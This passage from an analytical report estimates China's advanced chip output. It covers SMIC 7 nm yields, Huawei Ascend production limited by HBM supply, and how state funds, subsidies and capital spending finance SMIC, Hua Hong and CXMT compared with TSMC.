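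### From a wafer to a processor

The yield formula from the first section, e^(−DA), can be used to estimate how many working processors a wafer produces if the defect density D is known. SMIC does not publish D, but Epoch AI illustrates the effect of die size by assuming that a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip yields 70%. The defect density implied by that assumption can also be applied to the Ascend 950, which has two dies of about 400 mm². The resulting estimate is only illustrative, because nobody outside SMIC and its customers knows the true yield.

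1. A yield of 70% on 1.37 cm² implies a defect density of −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37, or about 0.26 per square centimetre.
2. At that density, a 4 cm² die yields e^(−0.26 × 4), or about 35%.
3. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 143 dies of this size. Dividing the areas gives 177, but the round edge cuts through many of them.
4. About 50 of the 143 dies work, which is enough for 25 processors.
5. A foundry that started 20,000 such wafers a month would make 20,000 × 12 × 25, or about 6 million processors a year.

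The answer depends heavily on the first step. Morgan Stanley put the yield of SMIC's 7 nm process at around 30% in 2025, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tăng gấp 5 lần sản lượng chip tiên tiến*, which gives no die size. The same 30% has very different consequences depending on which chip the bank had in mind:

| Assumed yield | Defects per cm² | Yield of a 400 mm² die | Two-die processors a year from 20,000 wafers a month |
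|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on a 137 mm² phone die | 0.26 | 35% | 6 million |
| 30% on a 665 mm² Ascend 910C die | 0.18 | 48% | 8 million |
| 30% on a 400 mm² die | 0.30 | 30% | 5 million |
| 30% on a 137 mm² phone die | 0.88 | 3% | 0.5 million |

So a 30% yield could be better than Epoch AI's 70% or far worse. The last row is hard to reconcile with Huawei's decision to build its 2026 accelerators around a 400 mm² die, because the company would be discarding 97 of every 100 dies.

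The simple formula also omits some factors that would raise the estimate and others that would lower it. Defects tend to cluster, which spares more large dies than the formula predicts, and a designer can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the chip. But packaging destroys some good dies. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages survive when it estimates how many processors Huawei's memory stock was enough for, and the same rate here would cut the 6 million to under 5 million.

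TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) is much more pessimistic. The firm believes that DUV lithography and an immature process will make yields on large dies too low for N+3 to be viable for data-centre chips. It may well be right about cost, since a foundry that discards two of every three dies pays three times as much for each good one. But a customer with no other supplier may accept the higher cost, and TechInsights itself acknowledges that China might keep developing the process without commercial success. Even at a 35% yield, a few thousand wafers a month would be enough for a million processors a year.

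### Why Huawei makes far fewer than that

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, a quarter of what the illustration gives for 20,000 wafers a month. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own expectations. Epoch AI reached it by asking how many processors each source of memory could supply:

| Processor | Units in 2026 | Memory |
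|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Cheaper memory that is not HBM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the 2024 stockpile and from smuggling in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI's 1.5 million figure counts finished processors with two logic dies each, so they need about 3 million dies. Some other figures for Huawei count dies instead. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei plans to make about 600,000 910Cs and as many as 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. Those 1.6 million dies are only about half as much silicon as Epoch AI's 1.5 million processors.

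Phones take a large share of the wafers. SMIC had given only a small part of its advanced capacity to the Ascend by September 2025, Patel and colleagues explain, because small phone processors yield better and make more business sense. Huawei sells phones in the tens of millions. Suppose it needs 30 million phone processors a year and that the defect density is again 0.26. Cambricon wants to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, a target that Tom's Hardware thinks depends on how SMIC divides its wafers among several important customers. If each of them uses as much silicon as an Ascend 950, the demand adds up as follows:

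| Product | Processors a year | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone processors, one 140 mm² die each | 30 million | 8,000 |
| Ascend 950PR and 950DT, two 400 mm² dies each | 1.07 million | 3,500 |
| Ascend 910C, two 665 mm² dies each | 430,000 | Up to 5,000 |
| Cambricon accelerators | 500,000 | 1,600 |
| Total | | About 18,000 |

This is close to Nikkei's figure of just under 20,000. The agreement is partly luck, because many of the inputs are guesses, but it shows that Nikkei's low figure is consistent with what Chinese companies appear to be selling. Demand from phones is also about to grow, because the folded Kirin 9050 Pro has two dies. If SMIC makes both on its advanced lines, each phone will take about 60% more wafers than before (slightly less than the increase in silicon, because smaller dies yield better).

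The 910C row has a range because SMIC did not make all of those dies. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of export controls, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI names Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, as the intermediary and values the wafers at roughly $500 million. Huawei drew on this stock while SMIC was still learning to make the part. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, most of them single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two dies each. Together these chips contain about 2 million dies, so the TSMC stock could have covered every Ascend sold in those two years. Huawei's sales up to 2025 are therefore almost no evidence of what SMIC can do. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by about the middle of 2026, so the second half of that year is the first real test of SMIC's capacity.

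Processors also take a long time to make. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished package, compared with about three for similar processes at TSMC, Tom's Hardware reports. In steady operation, a factory with a longer production time has the same output but more wafers in production at once, 160,000 instead of 60,000 for a line that starts 20,000 a month. When capacity is growing, output trails well behind. A wafer that SMIC starts in May yields finished Ascends in January, so any capacity SMIC added in the second half of 2026 contributes nothing to Huawei's total for that year. Engineers also wait longer to learn whether a process change improved the yield.

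### High-bandwidth memory

An HBM stack starts as DRAM wafers. The manufacturer etches narrow holes through the silicon and fills them with copper to form vertical wires called through-silicon vias. It glues each wafer to a rigid carrier, grinds it down to a few tens of micrometres, and cuts it into dies. Machines then stack eight or twelve dies on a base die and join them with tiny solder bumps. The stack works only if every layer and joint works, so each added layer lowers the yield. If each layer of an eight-layer stack has a 96% chance of success, 72% of the stacks work. At 84% per layer, only 25% do.

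The gap between those two cases is close to the real one between SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, and CXMT, China's best memory maker. CXMT's yields on HBM3E are 20% to 30%, against around 70% at SK Hynix, according to unnamed sources in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters story from October 2026. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3. CXMT still expected to begin limited production within two months, because Chinese AI chip companies could not get enough memory elsewhere. Some have turned to unofficial sellers, who can charge several times the normal price.

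Until 2026, Huawei relied on memory from abroad. The American export controls announced in December 2024 took full effect four weeks later. In those weeks Samsung, which had struggled to sell its HBM to Western accelerator makers, shipped 7 million stacks to China. Patel and colleagues estimate that China accumulated 13 million stacks in total, including earlier shipments and those from other suppliers. Each 910C has eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million processors.

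Epoch AI estimates how much of the memory stockpile was left for 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks. Huawei then built about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. These chips contain 6.1 million stacks, but making them used 7.6 million because 20% were lost in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for another 280,000 910Cs after the same losses. Epoch AI adds 150,000 more because smuggled memory probably replaced some of the stockpile in 2025, for a total of 430,000. It expects Huawei to use up the remaining stacks in 2026.

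The smuggling estimate is the weakest part of this. Epoch AI took the unusually high revenue of two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of selling restricted memory to China, treated it as revenue from smuggling, and divided it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues thought this channel had closed by September 2025, though they did not rule out others.

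Chinese production has to replace the stockpile. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025, then 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. XMC makes perhaps a tenth as much. Epoch AI uses these forecasts but assumes that CXMT reaches each rate only in December and that a processor is finished five months after its memory wafer is started. Memory for 2026 processors therefore comes from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026, when CXMT had barely begun to increase production. Together, these two assumptions cut Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from domestic HBM by three quarters.

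Even the reduced estimate may be too high. The 240,000 950DTs would need almost a million working stacks, and the processor requires at least HBM3-class memory. Chinese volume production had not begun by late November 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives 2027 as the earliest likely date. CXMT could have been quietly supplying Huawei with an older type, but nobody has shown that it was.

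The longer-term outlook for Chinese HBM is better. Analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by 2030. If the share it devotes to HBM keeps growing at the present rate, from about 9% to more than 30%, its HBM capacity would be roughly ten times what it was at the end of 2026. Two smaller Chinese memory firms, JHICC and Swaysure, may also be making HBM by then. Other chip designers will want some of this memory, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba increase their own production.

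### Huawei's substitutes: HiBL and HiZQ

Huawei's Ascend 950 chips use its own memory, HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT. Tom's Hardware describes both as HBM that Huawei developed with CXMT, but Epoch AI has good reasons to doubt that HiBL is HBM. The 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C, although both have 128 GB of memory. In a picture that supposedly shows the 950PR, the memory modules also sit too far from the compute dies for HBM, whose thousands of fine wires have to be very short. Epoch AI thinks HiBL is probably close to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones, which CXMT was already making in quantity. It could also be a custom design, since a company that buys from a single supplier has little need to follow an industry standard.

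HiZQ appears to be real HBM. Huawei's documentation lists the 950DT with either 144 GB or 96 GB, both at 4 terabytes a second. The smaller version probably has four stacks of eight layers instead of twelve, since a processor with one faulty stack out of four would have 108 GB and 3 terabytes a second. An inexperienced manufacturer can make shorter stacks more easily, and each processor then uses less of the scarce memory. The 96 GB version needs half as many stacks as a 910C, although each stack has to be better.

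By using LPDDR for half of its output, Huawei has avoided a collapse that SemiAnalysis predicted. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that without more foreign HBM Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026, and that CXMT's memory would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. They dismissed LPDDR as too slow for leading language models. Epoch AI's estimate for processors with Chinese HBM is almost the same, at 240,000. Epoch AI's total is much higher because it also counts the 950PR and processors made with the remaining foreign memory. Patel and colleagues seem to have estimated the HBM supply correctly but misjudged how Huawei would respond to the shortage. Whether the 950PR is an adequate replacement depends on how much of the work is reading prompts, the stage it was designed for.

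### Which shortage holds back production

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both argue that HBM is the bottleneck. Their most direct evidence is that Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM in trade talks in 2025 but, according to Patel and colleagues, did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. This is suggestive, although a negotiator might also leave out a request that has no chance of success. Chip companies' behaviour in 2026 also fits the argument. They are paying several times the usual price for smuggled memory and, according to The Standard, ordering from a supplier that has to discard or rework most of what it makes.

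Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, a commentary in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, that SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity is a more immediate constraint than design capability. This does not necessarily contradict Epoch AI, because a shortage of wafers could be worse than a shortage of design skill but milder than a shortage of memory. SMIC's own results are also ambiguous. Zhao said that the foundry could not fully meet demand, but he attributed the surge mainly to other parts that AI data centres need, such as power-management chips and components for optical links. SMIC makes most of those on older processes, so full factories do not prove that its 7 nm lines are the ones in short supply.

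Whether wafers or memory is the tighter limit on Huawei's AI processor output depends largely on which estimate of wafer capacity is correct. If Nikkei's figure of 20,000 wafers a month is right, the demand from phones, Ascends and Cambricon in the table above uses nearly all of the capacity, and Huawei would soon run short of logic dies if it got more memory. If SemiAnalysis' figure of 60,000 is right, the same demand would leave two thirds of the lines free for other work, and memory would clearly be the tighter limit.

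Even the higher figure would limit Huawei's output. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough HBM, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. At a defect density of 0.26, a wafer yields about 14 good 910C dies, enough for seven processors, so 5 million processors would take about 59,000 wafers a month. That is almost all the capacity SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to have, leaving little or nothing for phone chips. SMIC would need much better yields, or Huawei would have to switch to the 950's smaller dies, as it has now done.

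What limits Huawei's output also varies by product. HBM directly limits the 950DT and the 910C, but not the 950PR, whose supply depends on logic wafers, yield and packaging. Tom's Hardware reports that the planned 750,000 units of the 950PR are likely to fall short of demand. Huawei would presumably make enough to fill its orders if it could, so something other than HBM must be scarce too. Huawei's designs also suggest this, since the company shrank its dies, which saves wafers, at the same time as it removed HBM from half of its processors.

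Packaging is the least well documented of the possible limits. Chinese companies are strong in packaging. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and China can still import many of the machines they need. But JCET and Tongfu are also building lines to stack CXMT's memory, so HBM and finished accelerators may compete for the same engineers and equipment. Epoch AI assumes that HBM will limit production before packaging or logic does through 2028, and it notes that its figures would be upper limits if this assumption proved wrong.

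HBM is therefore the most likely bottleneck for processors that use it, but wafer supply is probably almost as limiting. If CXMT succeeds in increasing HBM production, the bottleneck will shift to SMIC's wafers. Epoch AI points out that the same shift could happen if Huawei gets more from each gigabyte of memory by pairing it with more logic.

### Dividing the wafers, and a second foundry

The Chinese government intends to coordinate the distribution of new advanced capacity, according to Nikkei's reporting in VnEconomy. Huawei would get the most, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Moore Threads and others. As long as wafers are short, a designer in this system depends on its allocation as much as on the quality of its chip.

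TSMC still takes some of the pressure off SMIC by making chips for Chinese customers, which leaves SMIC more capacity for AI. Chinese phone makers that don't face the same restrictions as Huawei, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, can have their processors made in Taiwan, so SMIC does not have to supply the whole domestic phone market. Patel and colleagues also believe that Huawei was still getting network switches and server processors from TSMC through shell companies in 2025.

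Huawei is also working to end its dependence on SMIC. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is adding two dedicated plants, whose ownership is unclear, and that their output could eventually exceed that of comparable lines at SMIC. Patel and colleagues expected these plants to free capacity at SMIC for Cambricon and others. Neither source gives a figure for the plants' current output. As of August 2026, SMIC was still the only Chinese company mass-producing 7 nm-class logic.

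The most concrete addition is the 7 nm line at Hua Hong's affiliate HLMC. When the project became public in March 2026, Reuters could not determine how the company had acquired the technology (Dawn, *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*, 2026). Three months later, Ahmad and Wagner explained that SMIC is licensing both N+2 and N+3 to HLMC because the government told it to. An ordinary foundry would be unlikely to license its most valuable process to its largest domestic rival, especially while its customers have nowhere else to go.

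A licence can save HLMC years of experiments, but it does not supply machines, and a recipe that works on one set of tools usually needs adjustment on another. HLMC's tools will differ somewhat from SMIC's because some of them come from SiCarrier. The line's first customer is Biren, a designer of AI processors that lost access to TSMC after the United States blacklisted it in 2023. Biren has used the line for tape-out, in which a foundry turns a finished design into a prototype for testing. Hua Hong's listed foundry company completed its purchase of 97.5% of HLMC in September 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*).

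HLMC planned to reach its first few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. That is far below the national target of 100,000, but at the yield in the illustration, 3,000 wafers a month would still be enough for about 900,000 processors the size of an Ascend 950 each year. A new line will start with a lower yield, and if its production times are like SMIC's, its first wafers would not become finished accelerators until well into 2027. The accelerators would also need memory, which SMIC's licence does not provide.

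## What the investment consists of, and what it has bought

A chipmaker pays for its machines years before they earn the money back, so China's expansion plans need investors who can wait. Reports on the spending often add up four things that work differently and partly overlap:

| Kind of support | Latest amount | Who provides it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| State equity | 344 billion yuan registered for the third national fund (May 2024) | Finance ministry, state banks, local funds | Buying shares in factories that private investors find too slow or risky |
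| Subsidies and tax relief | $473 million in grants and $220 million in tax relief for SMIC (2025) | Central and local government | Lowering a company's costs |
| Companies' capital spending | $8.1 billion at SMIC (2025) | The companies, from earnings, loans and investors' capital | Buildings and machines |
| Guaranteed demand | No published sum | Buyers under state guidance | Orders for chips that might otherwise lose to imports |

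### State equity, and how to count it twice

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, buys shares in chip companies and in individual factories. Its first phase started in 2014 with 138.7 billion yuan and its second in 2019 with 204 billion, according to The Star's *China sets up third fund with US$47.5bil to boost semiconductor sector* (2024). The third phase, at 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), is slightly larger than the first two together. The finance ministry holds 17% of it. Six state-owned banks pledged a third of its capital, according to MNI's *China Establishes National Fund For Integrated Circuit* (2024).

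These are registered amounts, which shareholders promise to pay in and the fund then invests over several years. One of the third phase's larger purchases is a stake in SMIC South, the subsidiary that runs SMIC's 7 nm process, according to Trivium China's *SMIC to expand 7nm capacity* (2026). In December 2025 SMIC South agreed to raise $7.78 billion from SMIC, the Big Fund and several Shanghai state funds. 聯合新聞網's *國家隊強力背書！ 大陸國家大基金持股中芯國際升至9.25%*, from a Taiwanese news site, gives enough detail to work out what the Big Fund paid:

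1. Of the $7.78 billion, $3.58 billion counts as registered capital and the rest is a premium, so investors paid about $2.17 per dollar of registered capital.
2. SMIC South's registered capital rose to about $10.1 billion, and the Big Fund's third phase got 8.36% of it, or $840 million.
3. At $2.17 per dollar, that stake cost about $1.8 billion, if everyone paid the same price.

The first two phases invested nothing in the deal, so their stakes shrank. Together, the three phases held 38% of SMIC South before the deal and 33% after.

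Adding the Big Fund's 344 billion yuan, SMIC South's $7.78 billion and SMIC's capital budget counts this $1.8 billion three times: when the state pays it into the fund, when the fund passes it to SMIC South, and when SMIC South buys machines with it. It also counts SMIC's own contribution twice, although SMIC was only moving money to a subsidiary.

In another large deal, SMIC issued shares worth 40.6 billion yuan ($6 billion) to buy the 49% of SMNC, its Beijing subsidiary, that it did not already own (Cao, 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). The Big Fund, one of the sellers, swapped its shares in SMNC for shares in SMIC, so the deal itself provided no new money for factories or machines. Cao nevertheless presents it as a sign that Beijing still relies on the fund to finance expansion.

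Funds also invest in other funds. In June 2026 CXMT led the creation of a 3.91 billion yuan fund for chip research. The other investors include a Shanghai state fund, an Alibaba affiliate and an affiliate of a toolmaker (Avcioglu, 2026, *Chinese chip firms launch $577M fund to boost tech race*). CXMT itself grew with state equity funding, so a tally of public and private money could count its 30% share of the fund as public, private or both.

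### Subsidies, tax relief and cheap capital

Direct subsidies are most clearly visible in SMIC's accounts. Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, counted $2.72 billion in government grants in its annual reports from 2018 to 2025, according to 聯合新聞網's *中芯國際業績亮眼 童振源：8年認列政府補助27.2億美元*. The grants equaled 5.8% of revenue but 49% of operating profit. Without them, SMIC would have made an operating loss in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2023. Tung's government has an interest in the matter, but the operating profits he uses match SMIC's published figures.

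The figure for SMIC's government grants depends heavily on which line of its accounts is used. Tung counts $473 million in grants for 2025. The list of one-off gains in SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) includes only $223 million of government funding, presumably because it leaves out recurring grants. Tax relief saved the company another $220 million that year.

Even the larger figures are small beside SMIC's $8.1 billion of capital spending. State equity supplied more, with outside shareholders in SMIC's subsidiaries, largely national and local funds, putting in $1.92 billion in 2025. Equity investors receive a stake in exchange for their money, but the investment can still contain a subsidy if they accept a lower return than a private investor would.

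The accounts allow a rough estimate of this hidden part. The outside shareholders' stakes had an average book value of $12.4 billion in 2025 and earned $304 million, a return of 2.4%. A private investor who wanted 8% would have expected about $990 million. The shortfall of about $690 million is as large as the grants and tax relief combined. The estimate is rough because the 8% is an assumption and some of these shareholders may be private. A fund can also recover the difference if it later sells its stake at a high price.

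The OECD used a similar method in 2019 to study 21 large chip companies around the world. It estimated that they received more than $50 billion in government support over 2014–2018, and found that most of the below-market equity went to Chinese firms. Comparing grants alone would therefore understate Chinese support relative to that of countries that mostly use grants and tax credits.

### Demand as a form of support

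A guaranteed customer can be worth more to a chipmaker than a grant, because a new production line improves with use and banks will lend against firm orders. Buyers bear the burden by paying more for a chip or accepting a weaker one, and it doesn't appear in any budget.

City News Service's *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash* describes how the state acts as an early customer for risky products, but its example is surgical robots for Shanghai's hospitals. The clearest case for AI processors is Beijing's restriction on Nvidia H200 imports, which leaves Chinese data centres with fewer alternatives to Huawei.

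This support is hard to measure from SMIC's sales. Customers in China provided 84% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2025 and 91% in the third quarter of 2026. State guidance may explain part of the rise, but American export controls also push Chinese designers towards SMIC, and some customers want a supplier nearby. Guaranteed demand therefore accounts for at most 91% of revenue, and probably much less.

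### SMIC's money and what it bought

SMIC paid $8.4 billion in cash for plant and equipment in 2025. (The usual figure of $8.1 billion is its reported capital expenditure, which probably differs because of the timing of payments.) Its cash flow statement shows where the money came from:

| Source of the $8.4 billion | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 3.2 |
| New capital and loans, after repayments | 2.7 |
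| Bank deposits and other investments, net | 1.9 |
| Lower cash balance | 0.6 |

The business itself thus paid for 38% of the year's investment. From 2021 to 2025 it paid for 53%, or $18 billion of the $34 billion invested. SMIC could not have grown nearly as fast on its own earnings.

SMIC added capacity for about 50,000 300 mm wafers a month in 2025, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026). Its spending works out to $162,000 per wafer of monthly capacity. 聯合新聞網 reports that Nexchip, a foundry controlled by the city of Hefei, is building a 35.5 billion yuan plant for 55,000 wafers a month at 40 and 28 nm. That is about $95,000 per wafer of monthly capacity. SMIC's higher cost is consistent with part of its budget going into advanced lines, where each wafer needs more machine time. It may also include machines that SMIC has paid for but not yet used.

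New machines reduce profits before they raise them. A company spreads the cost of a machine over its working life as a yearly charge called depreciation, which starts once the machine is ready for use, whether or not it is busy. SMIC's depreciation and amortisation doubled from $1.9 billion in 2021 to $3.8 billion in 2025, when it equalled 41% of revenue. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 38% in 2022 to 18% in 2024.

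SMIC's factories were nearly full in the last quarter of 2025, running at 95.7% of capacity, but its gross margin was only 19.2%, KrASIA reports. SMIC blamed depreciation. The Chinese news portal Sina, which TrendForce cites, put more blame on low yields at 7 nm. SMIC does not publish separate results for its advanced lines, so outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

Margins recovered in 2026:

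| 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Gross margin | Capacity used | Capital spending ($ billion) | Monthly capacity (300 mm wafers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 2.5 | 20.1% | 93.1% | 1.56 | 479,000 |
| Second quarter | 3.0 | 25.3% | 93.7% | 1.84 | 488,000 |
| Third quarter | 3.2 | 29.9% | 97.3% | 1.09 | 496,000 |

Part of the improvement came from higher prices. In the second quarter, average wafer prices rose 5.7% and shipments rose 14.4%, according to AnySilicon's *SMIC Q2 2026 Revenue Surpasses $3 Billion*. Demand grew mainly for supporting chips made on older processes, so the recovery is weak evidence of how profitable SMIC's 7 nm lines are.

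Investment gains also inflated reported profit. Profit for shareholders rose 111% in the first half of 2026, but only 63% without one-off items, according to SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026). The most important change for future investment was that operations brought in $3.2 billion in cash in those six months, nearly enough to cover the $3.4 billion of capital spending.

This growth has not raised SMIC's share of global foundry revenue, which was 5.3% in both 2022 and 2025, according to TrendForce figures that Tung cites, because advanced chips for AI expanded the market just as fast. That is a modest commercial result for $34 billion, and SMIC's return on equity in 2025 was only 3.3%. A government that mainly wants a domestic supply of chips would judge the result more favorably, because SMIC shipped 44% more wafers in 2025 than in 2021, and some of them carried processors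 that Chinese firms could not buy elsewhere.

### TSMC's budget

TSMC spends several times as much, and the gap is widening:

| Capital spending ($ billion) | SMIC | TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8.1 | 40–42 (forecast in October 2025) |
| 2026 plan | About 8 | 60–64 |
| First nine months of 2026 | 4.5 | 40.6 |

The 2025 range comes from Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, and the 2026 budget from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*. TSMC outspent SMIC by about five to one in 2025 and nine to one in the first nine months of 2026. In the third quarter TSMC spent $13.8 billion, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, so it spent about as much in one week as SMIC did in the whole quarter.

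The difference is probably even wider at the leading edge. *TSMC raises 2026 capex to as much as $64B* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that TSMC plans to spend 70 to 80% of its 2026 budget on its most advanced processes. That is at least $42 billion in one year, more than SMIC spent on all its processes, old and new, from 2021 to 2025. The entire third phase of the Big Fund, which has to support toolmakers and many other firms over several years, is also smaller than TSMC's 2026 budget.

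TSMC can afford this spending because its customers pay for it. Its gross margin in the third quarter was 66.4%, more than twice SMIC's. But the spending comparison doesn't show what SMIC could achieve with an equal budget. Much of TSMC's money goes into EUV machines and the processes that use them, and ASML could not sell those machines to SMIC at any price.

### Hua Hong, the Huawei-linked plants and the stock market

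Hua Hong relies even more on outside shareholders. It is building a plant in Wuxi with capacity for 55,000 wafers a month on specialty processes. 每日经济新闻's *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资约41.6亿美元 国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股* (2026) reports that the project company raised its registered capital from $6.7 million to $4.17 billion. Two Hua Hong companies together hold 51%. A Wuxi investment company took 20%, a sub-fund of the Big Fund's third phase 15%, and a state policy-finance vehicle 14%.

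TrendForce's *China’s Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026) gives the total investment in what appears to be the same plant as 3.8 billion yuan, or about $560 million. That cannot be the full cost of a factory with over $4 billion in capital. The figure may cover only part of the work, or it may be a misprint for 38 billion yuan. At 38 billion, the plant would cost about as much as Nexchip's.

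According to TrendForce, Hua Hong's HLMC purchase was for Fab 5, an existing factory. Like SMIC's purchase of the rest of SMNC, the deal changed who owns a factory without adding one to China's total. It is unclear from reports whether the deal included HLMC's new 7 nm line.

Spending on the plants linked to Huawei is the largest gap in any national estimate. Huawei has no listed shares, and nobody has published a budget for its two dedicated plants. China's investment in advanced logic chips therefore exceeds what SMIC and Hua Hong report, perhaps by a lot.

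The stock market has become another large source of money. CXMT raised $8.6 billion in its 2026 listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies, which is more than SMIC's annual capital spending. CXMT listed during a memory boom, after its first-quarter revenue had risen more than eightfold from a year earlier to 50.8 billion yuan, according to 聯合新聞網. Moore Threads and MetaX had listed on the same exchange in December 2025. Adding the money raised in a listing to the spending on machines it pays for would count the same investment twice.

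### Failures, corruption and the size of the waste

City News Service, a Shanghai outlet, argues that state shareholdings are a better tool than grants, and gives CXMT as its main example. The city of Hefei started with 10 million yuan in 2016, when the company had no products or customers. As a shareholder, Hefei can share in the gains, unlike a government that only gives grants. But this is a single investment, chosen as an example after it had succeeded in an exceptionally good market for memory. Judging the method would require the returns on all the chip companies that Chinese cities have backed.

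Some of the investment failed. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC), founded in 2017, planned to invest about 128 billion yuan and make chips at 14 nm and later 7 nm. It hired a former head of research from TSMC and bought an ASML lithography machine. The money ran out in 2020, the local government took over, and the company closed in 2021 without selling a chip. Chinese press reports said that its majority shareholder had never paid in its registered capital. Local officials had backed HSMC even though it had no tested process and no committed investor.

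In 2022, Chinese anti-corruption investigators opened cases against several people who ran the Big Fund, including its president, Ding Wenwu. Fortune (2024) mentions failures and corruption in earlier efforts but reports that two years later Beijing raised more money than ever for the fund's third phase. The cases show that some officials abused their positions, but not what share of the fund's investments was wasted. The fund also backed SMIC's most advanced production lines.

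Research on the effects of subsidies is less developed than research on their size. In a 2024 working paper that modelled the world chip industry, Pinelopi Goldberg and fellow economists found that Chinese subsidies were large but not exceptional for a market of China's size. Their early estimates also suggested that foundries learn less from their own production than people commonly assume, and that much of that learning crosses borders through customers and partners. If so, subsidising volume alone will improve Chinese yields more slowly than planners hope, especially at firms that export controls have cut off from foreign partners.

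### Money, machines or skill

SMIC's accounts show that a lack of money is not holding it back. At the end of 2025 it had $11.9 billion in cash, deposits and similar assets, and its net debt was 1.9% of its equity.

SMIC is also spending more slowly than it planned. To match its 2025 total, it would have to spend $3.6 billion in the last quarter of 2026, about twice its highest quarterly spending so far that year. Co-chief executive Zhao Haijun blamed long and uncertain delivery times for machines, according to 聯合新聞網's *中芯趙海軍：預計2026年營收超過120億美元 年增近3成*. He said the delays would not affect the year's expansion, but by the end of September SMIC had added only about 25,000 of the 40,000 wafers of monthly capacity it expected to add in 2026. Zhao described the shortage as worldwide, which means that export controls are not the only cause.

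SMIC normally keeps about 5% of its capacity free for research. In the third quarter it slowed its engineering and research wafers to fill urgent orders, and utilisation rose to 97.3%. SMIC has $11.9 billion in hand, so its need to choose between customers and process development is another sign that it cannot buy enough machines.

The effect of skill is harder to separate from that of machines. SMIC's annual report warns of a large shortage of experienced engineers across the industry. The company's research spending rose 1% in 2025, to $774 million, while revenue rose 16%, so a lack of cash cannot explain the slow growth in research spending. HLMC's new 7 nm line offers a partial test because it uses a process licensed from SMIC. If its yields stay well below SMIC's after a year or two on similar tools, the difference would point to skill. If both lines stop improving at the same yield,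 the machines or the process would be the more likely cause.

Money probably does limit Hua Hong. Its factories ran at 102.8% of their rated capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and it mostly uses older processes, for which foreign toolmakers face fewer restrictions. But it earned only $123 million in the third quarter, according to Feng's *Hua Hong Q3 profit jumps 147pc on AI-driven demand*. At that rate, Hua Hong would need more than four years of profit to cover its 51% share of the Wuxi plant's capital, though state shareholders let it build much sooner.

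Outside capital and loans let SMIC buy far more machines between 2021 and 2025 than its earnings would have allowed, including some it bought before the controls on them tightened. If the Big Fund gave SMIC another few billion dollars now, the company would probably hold it as cash for some time before the money increased its output of advanced chips.

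## What self-sufficiency means: factories, machines and materials

SMIC has money but cannot always get the machines it wants, so its growth depends on who makes them. China's stated aim is a self-sufficient chip industry. In the weakest sense, this means that the factories are in China, whoever built their machines. In a stronger sense, those factories no longer need new foreign machines. In the strongest sense, they also need no foreign parts, materials or repair engineers, and could keep working if every foreign supplier left.

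SMIC is self-sufficient in advanced chips only in the weakest sense, because it makes them in its own factories but relies on foreign machines. ASML machines print every advanced chip that China currently makes, including the Kirin 9030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

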